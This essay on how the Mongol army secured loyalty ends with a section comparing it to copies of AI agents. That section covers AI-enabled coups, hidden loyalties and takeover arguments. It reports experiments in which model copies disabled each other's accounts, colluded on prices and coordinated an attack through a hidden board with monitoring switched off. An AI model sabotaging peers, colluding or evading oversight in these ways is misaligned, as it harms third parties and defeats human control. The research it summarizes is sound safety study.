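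Events in Iran fit this well. On Ögedei's orders, four branches of the ruling family sent tax overseers to join Chormaqan. He put them all under a civil official, Chin Temür. When Dayir, a tamma commander on the eastern frontier, asked to govern Khurasan in north-eastern Iran, Ögedei kept Chin Temür in the post. In 1239–40 Ögedei transferred the taxes of all Chormaqan's conquests to Chin Temür's successor, which cost the army's officers much of their private income. *The Mongolian's First Noyan in the Middle East Cormagun*, a Turkish study, likewise finds a gradual shift from military to civil control.

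Fan finds Ostrowski's argument unconvincing because it depends heavily on the history of words. Allsen, who traced the central government to the khan's household, had also denied that it followed Chinese models. Civil and military roles also overlapped in practice. Ögedei himself made Chormaqan responsible for collecting tribute, and Grigor names thirteen commanders who shared out part of the country among themselves. In southern China in the 1270s, officers became overseers of the districts they had captured and kept their soldiers. Ögedei probably tried to impose separate civil and military officials where there were taxes worth collecting, rather than across the whole empire.

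### From surrender to service

Yan Shi, a Chinese warlord, is an example of how a foreign force entered the system. He surrendered in 1220 with 300,000 households and fought for the Mongols. They let him go on governing his district, Dongping in Shandong, because he already had offices and staff and they had few people who knew how to run farming country.

Mongol censuses in 1233 and 1236 registered more than 1,110,000 households in northern China, less than a seventh of the last Jin count. War and flight explain much of the drop, but many people must also have been hiding from the registrars or living under lords who did not report them.

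The Mongols had begun to levy soldiers by quota before these censuses. An order of 1229 required one soldier aged twenty to thirty from every ten, set up commanders of thousands, hundreds and tens, and held both overseers and local officials responsible for unfair selection. By 1241 about one household in seven in northern China had a hereditary duty to supply a soldier.

A commander might also have to send a son to court as a hostage, and the khan attached an overseer to the commander's unit. Around 1329, the garrison army that Ta'achar and Temütei founded in Henan, south of the Yellow River, had fifteen overseers for 34 units of a thousand. Matsuda reasons that a thousand with an overseer probably had a Chinese commander, since the Mongols had no need to supervise their own in this way. On paper the army had 235 units of a hundred, so each thousand contained only about seven on average.

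Steppe rulers had long sent newly conquered peoples into battle first. A note in *I will give the people unto thee* cites the eighth-century Uighurs, who always formed their vanguard from two peoples they had recently subdued, presumably so that unreliable troops would take the heaviest losses. Baiju, Chormaqan's successor, was more careful when he fought the Seljuk sultan of Anatolia in 1243. According to the Armenian historian Kirakos of Gandzak, he spread his bravest commanders among the foreign troops to prevent betrayal.

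### Garrisons with interests of their own

A garrison that stayed for decades acquired pastures, income and local allies. Juvaini complained that Chormaqan and Baiju regarded the conquered territory "as their own property". When Hülegü arrived in 1256 to rule over them, Baiju boasted of having subdued Anatolia himself. Hülegü executed him, took half his possessions and gave the army to Chormaqan's son. The soldiers are not known to have resisted.

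The garrisons on the frontier with India fared much worse. The Persian historian Wassaf says that Chinggis Khan had each of his four sons send a commander there with a thousand men. Ögedei sent more troops, again with separate commanders from several branches of the family. The contingents had no common commander, and each was loyal to the prince who had sent it. When Dayir's son raided villages under the ruler of Herat in 1247, both sides took the dispute to the head of Chaghadai's family rather than to the great khan.

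In 1252 Möngke put the troops, including those that belonged to Chaghadai's family, under his own man, Sali. After Möngke's death a prince of that family sent an envoy who won over Sali's officers and took Sali prisoner. Meanwhile Hülegü had fallen out with the descendants of Jochi, and three of their princes had died in his army. Their troops fled east to Negüder, a commander from Jochi's side, and together they seized the country between Ghazna and the Indian border.

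The Qara'unas, also called Negüderis, came out of these forces. Kawamoto (2017), in *チャガタイ・ウルスとカラウナス＝ニクダリヤーン*, traces them to two tümens that Ögedei had sent to the borders of Kashmir and India, and describes them as a people made up of several nomadic tribes. Marco Polo thought they were the children of Mongol fathers and Indian mothers. Shimo, in *The Qaraunas in the Historical Materials of the Ilkhanate*, finds the name used for a corps of 10,000 in the army of Mongol Iran, for rebels in Khurasan and for bandits who raided the south. The khans had taken these men from many units so that they would have no common loyalty, but within two generations they had formed a new one.

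### Li Tan's revolt

The Chinese warlords posed the opposite problem, because they had kept their followings intact. By the 1250s men such as Yan Shi's sons had inherited their fathers' districts and controlled both the soldiers and the taxes. When Ögedei gave parts of Dongping to Mongol princes and generals, one of Yan Shi's officials protested that this was no way to treat a loyal man.

Li Tan had inherited Yidu, also in Shandong. In 1262, while Kublai was fighting Ariq Böke, Li Tan killed the Mongol garrisons near him, handed three coastal cities to the Song and occupied Jinan. According to the *Yuan shi*, his son had been a hostage in the capital but escaped in time, using a relay of horses that Li Tan had secretly set up along the road. The other Chinese lords did not join him. Kublai's forces, many of them Chinese, besieged Jinan, and the Chinese general Shi Tianze had Li Tan executed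 that summer.

Kublai then set out to reduce the power of the lords, including those who had stayed loyal. He separated military from civil office, limited how many commands one family could hold, and in 1264 ended hereditary rule over districts. Shi Tianze volunteered his own family first, and seventeen of his relatives gave up their commands in a day. The year after the revolt, Kublai ordered commanders in China to send sons to court, which suggests that he still thought hostages were useful. He also reorganized the garrison troops descended from Muqali's five peoples, and in 1284 his officials proposed placing them under the crown prince.

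### Which method held better?

| Force | How the Mongols organized it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chormaqan's army | Men from many units, one commander | Passed to Hülegü in 1256 with no known revolt |
| Henan army | Mongols from many units, with Chinese thousands beside them | Still in service in the 1320s |
| Indian frontier | Contingents from several princes, separate commanders | Broke up in the 1260s |
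| Li Tan's troops | Left whole under a hereditary lord | Revolted in 1262 |
| Shi Tianze's troops | Left whole under a hereditary lord | Helped defeat Li Tan |
| Armenian and Georgian troops | Left whole under their princes | Revolted in 1259–61, fought for the Mongols in 1270 |

Mixed armies seem to have been safer against revolts by conquered peoples, since no native lord could call out men who came from fifty different places. Troops left intact could rebel together, though most did not. Intact forces could also be useful against Mongols. In 1270, Armenian and Georgian forces helped Hülegü's son Abaqa capture Tegüder, a grandson of Chaghadai who had been plotting with his relatives. This is not a fair comparison, however, because the Mongols usually left a force intact when its leader had surrendered early and proved useful.

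Mixing soldiers did little to protect an army from quarrels within the ruling family. Peter Jackson argues that the tamma system multiplied the occasions for these quarrels. Fan objects that Jackson doesn't separate the effect of mixing soldiers from the effect of sending princes on campaign. The example of the Henan army supports Fan's objection. Ta'achar's men also came from the princes' units, along with the guard, but they served under a commander the khan had chosen, whereas on the Indian frontier each prince's men kept their own commander.

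*Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* quotes Marco Polo's report that Kublai rotated his garrisons in China, along with their captains, every two years. The Henan army rotated the troops it sent to distant posts, but its home bases hardly moved in a century, and its command stayed in two families for generations. Soldiers had to pay for their own marches to the north-west, and some sold their fields, and even their wives and children, to do so.

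## Whether organization stood in for better weapons

The Mongol armies that conquered northern China and Iran fought with much the same bows and swords as the men they beat, and the Jin also had weapons that the Mongols lacked. Many historians think organization made up for the lack of better weapons. The claim is hard to test because Temüjin usually changed several things at once. But two great battles he fought on the steppe, little more than a year apart, allow some comparison. He fought one before he divided his army into tens, hundreds and thousands and the other just after, both against enemies armed like his own men.

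### Before and after the count

At the Qalaqaljit sands in the spring of 1203, Ong Khan sent his Kereyits forward in waves. The Uru'ut and the Mangqut, each under its own lord, beat the first wave. A Kereyit commander, Achiq-Shirun, then wounded the Mangqut leader Quyildar, and the Mangqut turned back to protect him. Jürchedei and his Uru'ut beat the next three waves, including Ong Khan's thousand bodyguards. Late in the day Ong Khan's son Senggüm charged without asking his father, and an arrow hit him in the cheek (§171). The Kereyits gathered around him, and Temüjin got away.

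The old followings had fought very well, and Temüjin retreated mainly because he had too few men. Achiq-Shirun advised Ong Khan not to fight again the next day, since most of the Mongols were already on the Kereyit side with Jamuqa, Altan and Quchar (§174). Better drill could not have brought those men back. Temüjin still had not divided his army into tens and thousands when he surprised the Kereyit camp that autumn and destroyed Ong Khan's power.

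In 1204 Chinggis marched against the Naiman, who, according to the *Secret History*, had more men and fatter horses. Tayang Khan wanted to withdraw across the Altai, let the Mongols wear out their thin horses following him, and then turn on them. The plan was sensible, but his son Güchülük called him a woman for it, and the commander Qorisu Bechi told him that his father had never shown an enemy his back. Tayang lost his temper and rode out to fight (§194). The Mongols surrounded him on the heights of Naqu Cliff. His men tried to escape in the night, and many fell to their deaths (§196).

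A good deal had changed between the two battles besides the count:

| | Qalaqaljit, spring 1203 | Naqu Cliff, 1204 |
|---|---|---|
| Temüjin's army | Separate followings under their own lords | Tens, hundreds and thousands under officers he had named, with many former Kereyit subjects |
| Choice of time | Ong Khan's; Temüjin had one night's warning | Temüjin's; the Önggüt had told him of the Naiman's plans (§190) |
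| Enemy leader | Ong Khan, who had ruled for decades | Tayang, whose own commander thought him a coward |
| Jamuqa | With the Kereyit, but sent Temüjin their battle plan | With the Naiman, but deserted them during the battle |
| Deception | None recorded | Five camp fires for every man |

Any of these could have decided the second battle, and the new units were only months old when they fought it. The *Secret History* also portrays Tayang as a comic figure who climbs higher up the mountain each time Jamuqa describes another terrifying Mongol general (§195). The Naiman are braver in Rashid al-Din's account, where a group of commanders left their dying khan on the hillside and fought until they were all dead, and Temüjin admired them for it.

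The new officers probably helped with simple tasks, such as getting every man to light his fires and keep his place in formation. *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* says that standard units made training easier, but that benefit needed more time than Temüjin had in 1204.

### The Jin

Decimal units alone can't have given the Mongols their advantage, because the Jin had used them for a century. By one estimate, the Jin had about half a million soldiers in the 1190s. Chinggis Khan invaded in 1211 with two armies of 50,000 men each, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Jurchen Jin Dynasty*. The defenders had crossbows, walled cities and gunpowder, and by about 1198 they had finished more than 2,000 kilometres of ditches and earth ramparts along the northern frontier.

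The ramparts were little use because the Önggüt, who were supposed to guard them, had sided with the Mongols. The Jin lost repeatedly in the open field. At the Juyong pass, north-west of modern Beijing, Jebe found the way blocked and pretended to retreat. The Jin troops pursued him until they filled the valleys. Then he turned and attacked, and Chinggis Khan's main force came up behind him (§247). The trick required men who would flee and stop on command, and years of hunting in formation would have helped prepare them for this.

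The two armies also chose their commanders differently. Chinggis Khan had appointed his commanders of thousands himself, mostly five years earlier, whereas many heads of Jin meng'an had inherited the post from their grandfathers. But the age of the units may explain more than their design. When the Jurchen units were new, they destroyed the Liao empire and took northern China from the Song within about fifteen years, against much larger populations.

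The Jin were also politically unstable. Before one battle, their commander sent a Kitan officer, Ming'an, to ask Chinggis Khan why he had come. Ming'an delivered the question and then changed sides. In 1213 a Jin general had the emperor murdered. The following year, frontier troops near the capital mutinied and joined the Mongols. The Mongols had meanwhile driven off horses from the Jin state herds, which made it harder for the Jin to replace their cavalry.

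Late in the war the Jin found troops who could beat the Mongols. The "Loyal and Filial Army" consisted of Uighurs, Naimans, Kipchaks and others who had deserted or escaped from the Mongols. The government chose them for their skill at shooting from horseback, paid them three times the ordinary wage and put them directly under its military bureau. In 1228, according to the dynasty's official history, 400 of them routed 8,000 Mongols, though the numbers are hard to believe. Like Chinggis Khan's soldiers, these men had left their old lords and depended on a single employer. They were also notorious for crime, which the court excused because good defectors were rare.

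Organization could not replace siege equipment against walled cities. In 1212 an arrow wounded Chinggis Khan outside Datong, the Jin's western capital, and he gave up the siege. The main capital fell in 1215 only after a long blockade had starved it. According to the *Yuan shi*, a Mongol named Anmuhai told the khan that stone-throwing machines mattered most in attacking cities; the khan put him in charge of them, and he trained about five hundred men. Xue Talahai, a local man who went over to the Mongols in 1214 with some three hundred followers, received a similar command. The Mongols learned most of their siege technique from people like Xue and put them to work under their own officers.

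Even then the Jin had the better weapons. At Kaifeng, their last great capital, the defenders in 1232 hurled bombs with cast-iron cases that could pierce armour, and used lances fitted with tubes that shot fire about ten feet. The Mongols thought little of most Jin weapons but feared these. They failed to storm the city, which held out until hunger, disease and the emperor's flight led one of its commanders to surrender it in 1233. The war lasted 23 years, and the Song helped the Mongols in its final siege.

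### Parwan and Ayn Jalut

The Mongols also lost with the same organization. At Parwan in 1221, Jalal al-Din of Khwarazm had his men shoot on foot, holding their horses by the reins. Shigi Qutuqu told his soldiers to set up felt dummies on their spare horses to make the army look larger, much as the camp fires had in 1204. Some of Jalal al-Din's men wanted to flee at the sight, but he kept them in place. The next day they wore down the Mongol charges, then mounted and drove the Mongols from the field.

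Jalal al-Din lost the campaign anyway. Juvaini says two of Jalal al-Din's commanders quarrelled over a captured Arab horse, and one struck the other on the head with a whip. Jalal al-Din did not punish the attacker because he could not be sure that the man's troops would accept it. The injured commander left that night with his followers. Chinggis Khan arrived with his main army, and by the end of the year Jalal al-Din had lost what was left of his army on the bank of the Indus.

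The Mongols stayed together after losing a battle, while the coalition that had beaten them broke up over its booty, as Temüjin's own coalitions used to. Chinggis Khan's larger army and better generalship also counted for a lot at the Indus.

The Mamluks, who defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine in 1260, had solved the problem of divided loyalty differently. Dealers bought boys abroad, mostly Kipchaks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and sold them in Egypt. The boys became Muslims, trained for years in barracks and were freed as professional cavalrymen. They were loyal to the master who had bought and freed them and to the comrades they had grown up with. A Mongol soldier usually kept his family and herds, even if the khan had moved him into a new unit, but a Mamluk had lost his kin for good. His sons normally couldn't join the same regiments, so the next generation of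 soldiers had no relatives in the country either.

The two sides at Ayn Jalut differed in more than organization, so the battle is not a clean test of the two systems. Hülegü had taken most of his army out of Syria, leaving his general Kitbuqa with perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 men. The Mamluks rode larger horses and probably had more armour and arrows. A Syrian prince, al-Ashraf Musa, deserted the Mongol side with his troops during the battle. The Mongols had let him keep his own following when he submitted, as they did with many allies.

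The Mamluks' loyalty also had narrow limits. They fought together effectively against the Mongols even though they belonged to rival households, but within two months of the victory, Baybars and several other officers murdered Qutuz, the sultan who had led them, and Baybars took the throne.

### Horses and rain

Horses are the simplest rival explanation. A Mongol with five of them could cover long distances and keep a fresh mount for battle, whereas a Jurchen cavalryman of the early Jin went to war with two, and his attendant brought two more. The extra horses help explain how Chinggis Khan could choose where to fight in China and get away when a battle went badly. They don't explain his victories over the Kereyit in 1203 and the Naiman in 1204, since both had the same kind of horses, nor why earlier steppe peoples with plenty of horses built much smaller empires.

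The weather may explain where the extra horses came from. Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014), in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, measured the rings of 107 living and dead pines on a lava field in central Mongolia, where there is so little soil that a dry summer leaves a thin ring. By comparing the rings with modern weather records, they estimated how wet each summer had been over 1,112 years. They found severe drought in the 1180s and then, from 1211 to 1225, fifteen consecutive years wetter than the long-term average, the longest such run in the record. Other single years were wetter, but a long run without drought helps herders a great deal because one drought can undo several seasons of herd growth.

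Pederson and colleagues suggest that drought worsened the wars of Temüjin's youth, and that later wet years produced the grass to feed a large court and army. The wet years plausibly helped the later conquests, but Temüjin had already defeated the Tatars, Kereyit, Naiman and Merkit by 1206, five years before they began. He invaded the Jin in the first wet year, before his herds could have benefited much. Rain also fell on everyone's pasture, so it could have made a strong ruler stronger, but it didn't decide that Temüjin would be the ruler. The wet years ended with a four-year drought from 1226, but the empire kept growing, helped by what it took from conquered countries.

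*Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households* (Shultz and Costopoulos 2019) suggests how grass might be connected to political power. Its model starts with 100 households of 60 animals each. Herds grew by 10 per cent at each step until the pasture was full, and each household had a 5 to 20 per cent chance per step of a disaster that killed half its animals. Any household that fell below 60 animals asked for help from one with more than 800, received 60 animals and became its client. At a disaster risk of 20 per cent, the average loss of 10 per cent per step (0.20 × 0.50) cancelled out the growth, and every household eventually died out. With lower risk and rich pasture, a single patron could end up with 80 or 90 clients.

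The simulation helps show how good years could build large followings. However, its households never raid anyone, and a patron loses his clients as soon as his herd falls below 500. It models the old kind of steppe lordship, which depended on the lord staying rich, so it doesn't explain why Chinggis Khan's followers stayed with him in bad years too.

Drought in the countries the Mongols attacked may also have helped them. In *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used tree rings from European Russia to identify a drought from 1230 to 1238, of a severity expected about once in 250 years. The Mongols set out on their great western campaign in 1236 and reached the Russian principalities in December 1237. The researchers argue that farming societies used to a moist climate can cope with a short drought, but that nine years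 of drought would have exhausted their stores. They also warn that climate does not itself cause historical events.

According to these studies, drought helped Temüjin rise, rain helped him expand, and drought in Russia helped his grandsons. Each claim may be right, but historians could explain almost any weather as helpful after the fact. Older theories held that drought at home drove the Mongols to conquer, whereas the tree rings suggest that the years from 1211 to 1225 were wet. Amy Hessl, who worked on the 2014 study, told Scientific American that climate may have played a part but was certainly not the only influence.

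### Divided enemies and great generals

Almost every state the Mongols beat was divided. Besides the quarrels within the Naiman and the Jin, the Russian princes fought one another. In 1219 the shah of Khwarazm spread his army among his cities instead of meeting the invaders in the field, probably in part because he didn't trust his generals with a large army. The Mongols could therefore defeat his garrisons one at a time.

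Enemy disunity explains a large share of the Mongols' victories, perhaps more than anything the Mongols did themselves. But disunity was normal on the steppe and common elsewhere, and for a long time no neighbour had been able to exploit it on this scale. Only a less divided rival could do so, and before 1203 Temüjin's own following was no more united than his enemies.

The Mongols also had exceptional generals, above all Sübe'etei, Jebe and Muqali. Shigi Qutuqu led soldiers of the same kind at Parwan and lost, which suggests how much the commander mattered. But Chinggis Khan could draw men from many units for his best generals, whereas under the old arrangements Jebe would have had to persuade other lords to lend him men, with no guarantee that they would come. The shah feared what a successful general might do to him, but Chinggis Khan could send one away with a large army for years, partly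 because the men's families, and often the officers' sons, remained within his reach.

### What research on modern armies adds

Political scientists have studied the same problem with much better data. In *Divided Armies* (2020), Jason Lyall argues that armies fight worse when the state persecutes some of its soldiers' ethnic groups or treats them as second-class citizens. Such soldiers have less reason to risk their lives, and commanders who distrust them choose clumsier tactics and keep units apart to prevent plots. Lyall's data cover conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and, according to a review from NDU Press, include 825 observations, each of one side in a war. *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), a collection of reviews of the book, reports that as inequality inside an army rises, the army becomes more likely to lose more men than it kills, suffer mass desertion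 or defection, and station troops behind its own lines to stop soldiers from running.

Equal treatment doesn't guarantee success. About a quarter of the armies with the least inequality (119) still lost more men than they killed, and 99 suffered mass desertion. Morocco's army had almost no inequality when it fought Spain in 1859–60, but it performed badly. Alexander Downes, one of the reviewers, concludes that equality may be necessary for fighting well but isn't enough.

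Lyall's evidence bears only partly on Chinggis Khan's mixing of peoples, because it measures how a state treats groups, not whether men from different groups serve together. Men in an all-Onggirat unit could be privileged even if those in a mixed unit were treated very unequally. The finding fits best where Chinggis Khan gave conquered people a real place in his system, as he did with the Merkit man and the Kereyit man who each led a hundred in his personal thousand. It fits the Chinese wars badly. The Mongols levied soldiers from conquered peoples by force and drove prisoners ahead of them at sieges, yet still won, perhaps because their core of steppe cavalry did not depend on the prisoners' goodwill.

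Temüjin's fair treatment of the Kereyits may also have been partly a result of his victory. Downes suggests that rulers exclude other groups when they feel threatened by them. In his example, from nineteenth-century Sudan, a religious leader called the Mahdi tried to unite the tribes. His successor had weaker claims and several rivals, so he relied on his own tribe and attacked the others. Temüjin may similarly have been able to treat ordinary Kereyits well because he had already removed the men who could lead them against him.

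Scholars also disagree about why soldiers fight. In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued that German soldiers in the Second World War kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the small group they ate and slept beside. The historian Omer Bartov objected that losses on the eastern front destroyed those groups so quickly that ideology must have mattered more. The Mongol ten resembles the group that Shils and Janowitz described. If they were right, its members could fight for one another without sharing an ancestor, but they needed time together, and a ten that kept losing men would have had less of it.

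Harsh discipline is harder to compare. Armies that threaten their own men with death do badly in Lyall's data, and the Mongols did very well. But modern commanders have often used such threats on groups they distrusted, whereas the rules Carpini described applied to every unit of ten.

### Desertion, plunder and divided armies

Organization probably deserves most credit for keeping commanders from leaving with their men. Before 1203 Temüjin lost Sacha, Altan, Quchar and Daritai, and the last three took much of his strength with them. The *Secret History* mentions no steppe commander who took his thousand over to a foreign enemy between the quriltai of 1206 and Chinggis Khan's death. Its author may have left some out, but he had described the earlier desertions openly. Victory also played a part, since few men want to leave a lord who keeps winning. The retreat from Parwan is therefore useful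 evidence, because the Mongol army stayed together after a bad defeat there.

The organization also made it easier to delay plundering until the enemy was beaten, since every man now had an officer close by who could enforce the ban on stopping for booty. Toquchar and the khan's own sons still broke discipline in Khwarazm, but the Mongols lost no campaign because of those offences, whereas Jalal al-Din lost his because of a quarrel over one horse after Parwan.

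Chinggis Khan's armies could also separate and reunite. Among his early allies, Toghrul had come late and Sacha had not come at all. In the winter of 1219–20 Chinggis Khan left Chaghadai and Ögedei to besiege Otrar, on the shah's frontier, sent Jochi down the Syr Darya river and crossed the desert to Bukhara himself. Chaghadai and Ögedei rejoined him at Samarkand in the spring. Good horses made such marches possible, but a khan would divide his army in enemy country only if he expected the other parts to obey him out of his sight.

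That expectation lasted only as long as the ruling family agreed. After Ayn Jalut, Hülegü had a much larger army that he could have used to take revenge on the Mamluks. But from 1262 he had to use it in the Caucasus against his cousin Berke, Jochi's son, and he never returned to Syria.

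## What the case suggests about AI systems that share one loyalty

Chinggis Khan needed gifts, hostages and years of war to make his commanders act together out of his sight. Some writers on artificial intelligence think AI systems could act together unsupervised from the start. A company can train one model and run thousands of copies of it, each an "agent", a program that carries out tasks by itself. The copies have no rival lineages or herds to protect. If they also shared one loyalty, they might work together more closely than any human army.

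### Is cohesion a source of power?

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive do the work of 30,000 middle managers. Patel argues that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem (employees pursuing their own interests instead of their employer's), because all the copies would have the same aims and judgment. They would also send what they learned to a central AI, losing almost no information. A Mongol order passed through four men between the khan and the rider, each with relatives and animals of his own, whereas in Patel's firm the leader would in effect hold every post.

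Patel was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and its human shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is closer to the Mongol case because it deals with loyalty to a person. Anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The report warns that an AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove this check. It also considers AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but secretly serve one person. Chinggis Khan, by contrast, announced his rewards to the whole quriltai so that everyone knew whom to serve.

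In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo gave reasons to doubt that conquerors need much cohesion. He looked at three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and the Spanish later fought each other there. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal while rivals at home worked against him. Kokotajlo attributes their success to a moderate lead in technology and to better strategy and diplomacy. He suggests that the conquerors were presumably united "in the ways that mattered", but this is hard to test if victory is the only sign of unity. He expects AI systems to coordinate well, but thinks they could take over even while competing fiercely with each other.

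None of these works examines the Mongol army. Kokotajlo names Chinggis Khan once, in a passing list of successful conquerors.

### Do copies cooperate?

Several experiments have used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each. But if the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating looks better.

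*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to players who are similar but not identical. Let *b* be the chance that the other player would switch from cooperating to defecting if you did. With the points above, defecting then earns 1 × *b* + 5 × (1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b* on average, which is no better than the 3 points for mutual cooperation once *b* reaches one half. Philosophers disagree about this argument. Causal decision theorists hold that you should defect even against a copy, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

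The researchers gave nine language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a score for how similar they were to their opponent. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose from 0 to 100 per cent, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher scores.

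The cooperation in this experiment looks more like calculation than loyalty, since the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise. The theory's guarantee weakens as groups grow. If *n* players all have the same *b*, a stable outcome can fall short of the best common one by up to 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs. With *b* at 0.95, that limit is 5 per cent for two players, 37 per cent for ten and more than 99 per cent for a hundred. Actual shortfalls may be smaller, but the models did find it much harder to cooperate in a game with more than two players.

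*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested four models in a longer game. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The choice of opponent label changed contributions by up to about 4 points. When told they were playing themselves, most models tended to contribute less if their instructions put collective welfare first, and more if the instructions were selfish.

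The effect was smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them. They then had four real copies of each model play together. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, but Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less. These models are old, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons in this last study were statistically significant. The opponent's name clearly affected how much the models gave, but it didn't reliably make them cooperate.

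### Names and factions

Chinggis Khan mixed people from defeated groups, but a century later Mongols still knew which tribe they belonged to. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether group names can split a group of AI agents. The researchers put 9 to 25 agents running on three to five models into games that the whole group won or lost together. In one game, three-quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In another, they had to agree on which agents to remove.

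When agents could see which model each of the others was, they split into factions by model. This happened in all 24 experiments with visible names and in none of the 12 without them. When the researchers shuffled the names, the factions still followed them, so agents sided with others that only appeared to be the same model. Colour labels such as teal and maroon had the same effect. In the cooperative games, groups with visible names took on average 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent.

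The games may exaggerate the problem, because an agent that must pick a leader for no particular reason may use a label only because it sees no other difference. But the result resembles the history of the thousands, where families unrelated to a commander seem to have taken his people's name and kept it for generations.

### Copies with different orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the Mongols' own quarrels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon treated one another's work as sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work.

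The company ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Newer models therefore seem better at noticing that another agent simply has different orders, though some locked the other agents out before making peace. Similarly, the Mongol garrisons on the Indian frontier broke up because their soldiers came from one empire but took orders from different princes.

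Copies can also work together when nobody wants them to. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without it they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests, coordinating through a hidden message board. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organized themselves into roles nobody had designed. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under a lead agent helped make them defer to one another. It had turned off its monitoring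 for these tests and used models with weaker safeguards, so the case is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### The Mongol devices and their counterparts

| Mongol device | Nearest counterpart for AI copies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Units of ten, a hundred and a thousand | Agents working under a lead agent | One lead agent could direct far more than ten others |
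| Mixing defeated peoples | Common training, or hiding which model each agent is | Copies start out alike, so they also share faults |
| Companions | Training a model to serve one person or company | The copy never chose its lord |
| Officers' sons in the guard | Control of the computers the copies run on | A copy has no son to lose |
| Promotion by merit | Copying the best performer | The skill doesn't die with its owner |
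| Death for the whole ten | Copies that report one another | A copy has less to fear from its own deletion, as far as anyone knows |
| Ban on changing units | Fixed instructions | Messages from other agents can still draw a copy away |

Hierarchy made little difference when Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had to take orders from an agent that Anthropic named chief executive, others had fixed roles, and others formed their own teams, but all the games were bad. In the groups using older models, more of the work was wasted as the number of agents rose, because the agents' changes to the program often conflicted.

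Another of Anthropic's tests shows how easy it is to overrate organization. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in software, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the software. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same amount of computing per flaw. As with Temüjin's victory over the Naiman in 1204, organization was not the only thing that had changed.

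Copies also do not automatically share what they know. In a test of group decisions, Anthropic divided the facts among four agents so that the evidence they all had pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. This is a problem for Patel's firm today, although he expects future copies to exchange their internal states directly instead of talking.

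Copying AI agents would help most with promotion. Chinggis Khan had only one Sübe'etei, and he promised commands to his officers' descendants without knowing whether they would be any good. A company could put copies of its best agent in every post, but any weakness in that agent would then be in every post too. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a shared project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. By contrast, when Shigi Qutuqu lost at Parwan, a different commander could take over, and Chinggis Khan himself led the main army against Jalal al-Din.

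Anderson also worries that if something in a shared workplace, such as a misleading message, leads one copy to misbehave, it may do the same to many others at once. He therefore recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family. Chinggis Khan mixed his soldiers so that no lord could call them all out against him, and an overseer of AI systems might mix models for the same reason. The copies in the Hugging Face attack are not known to have reported each other, whereas a Mongol who saw his comrade preparing to flee could save his own life by reporting him.

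### Where would a common aim come from?

Most of the Mongol methods for securing loyalty worked on men who might have wanted something else. A soldier had a family and animals in his commander's pastures, hoped for booty and feared execution. A copy of an AI model has none of these, so its owner may not need hostages to keep it from deserting for gain. But training alone doesn't settle what a copy will work for. Anthropic's three copies had the same training, and one sentence in their orders was enough to set them against each other. Thousands of copies would share a loyalty only if someone gave it to them, it arose by accident in training, or it spread from one agent to another.

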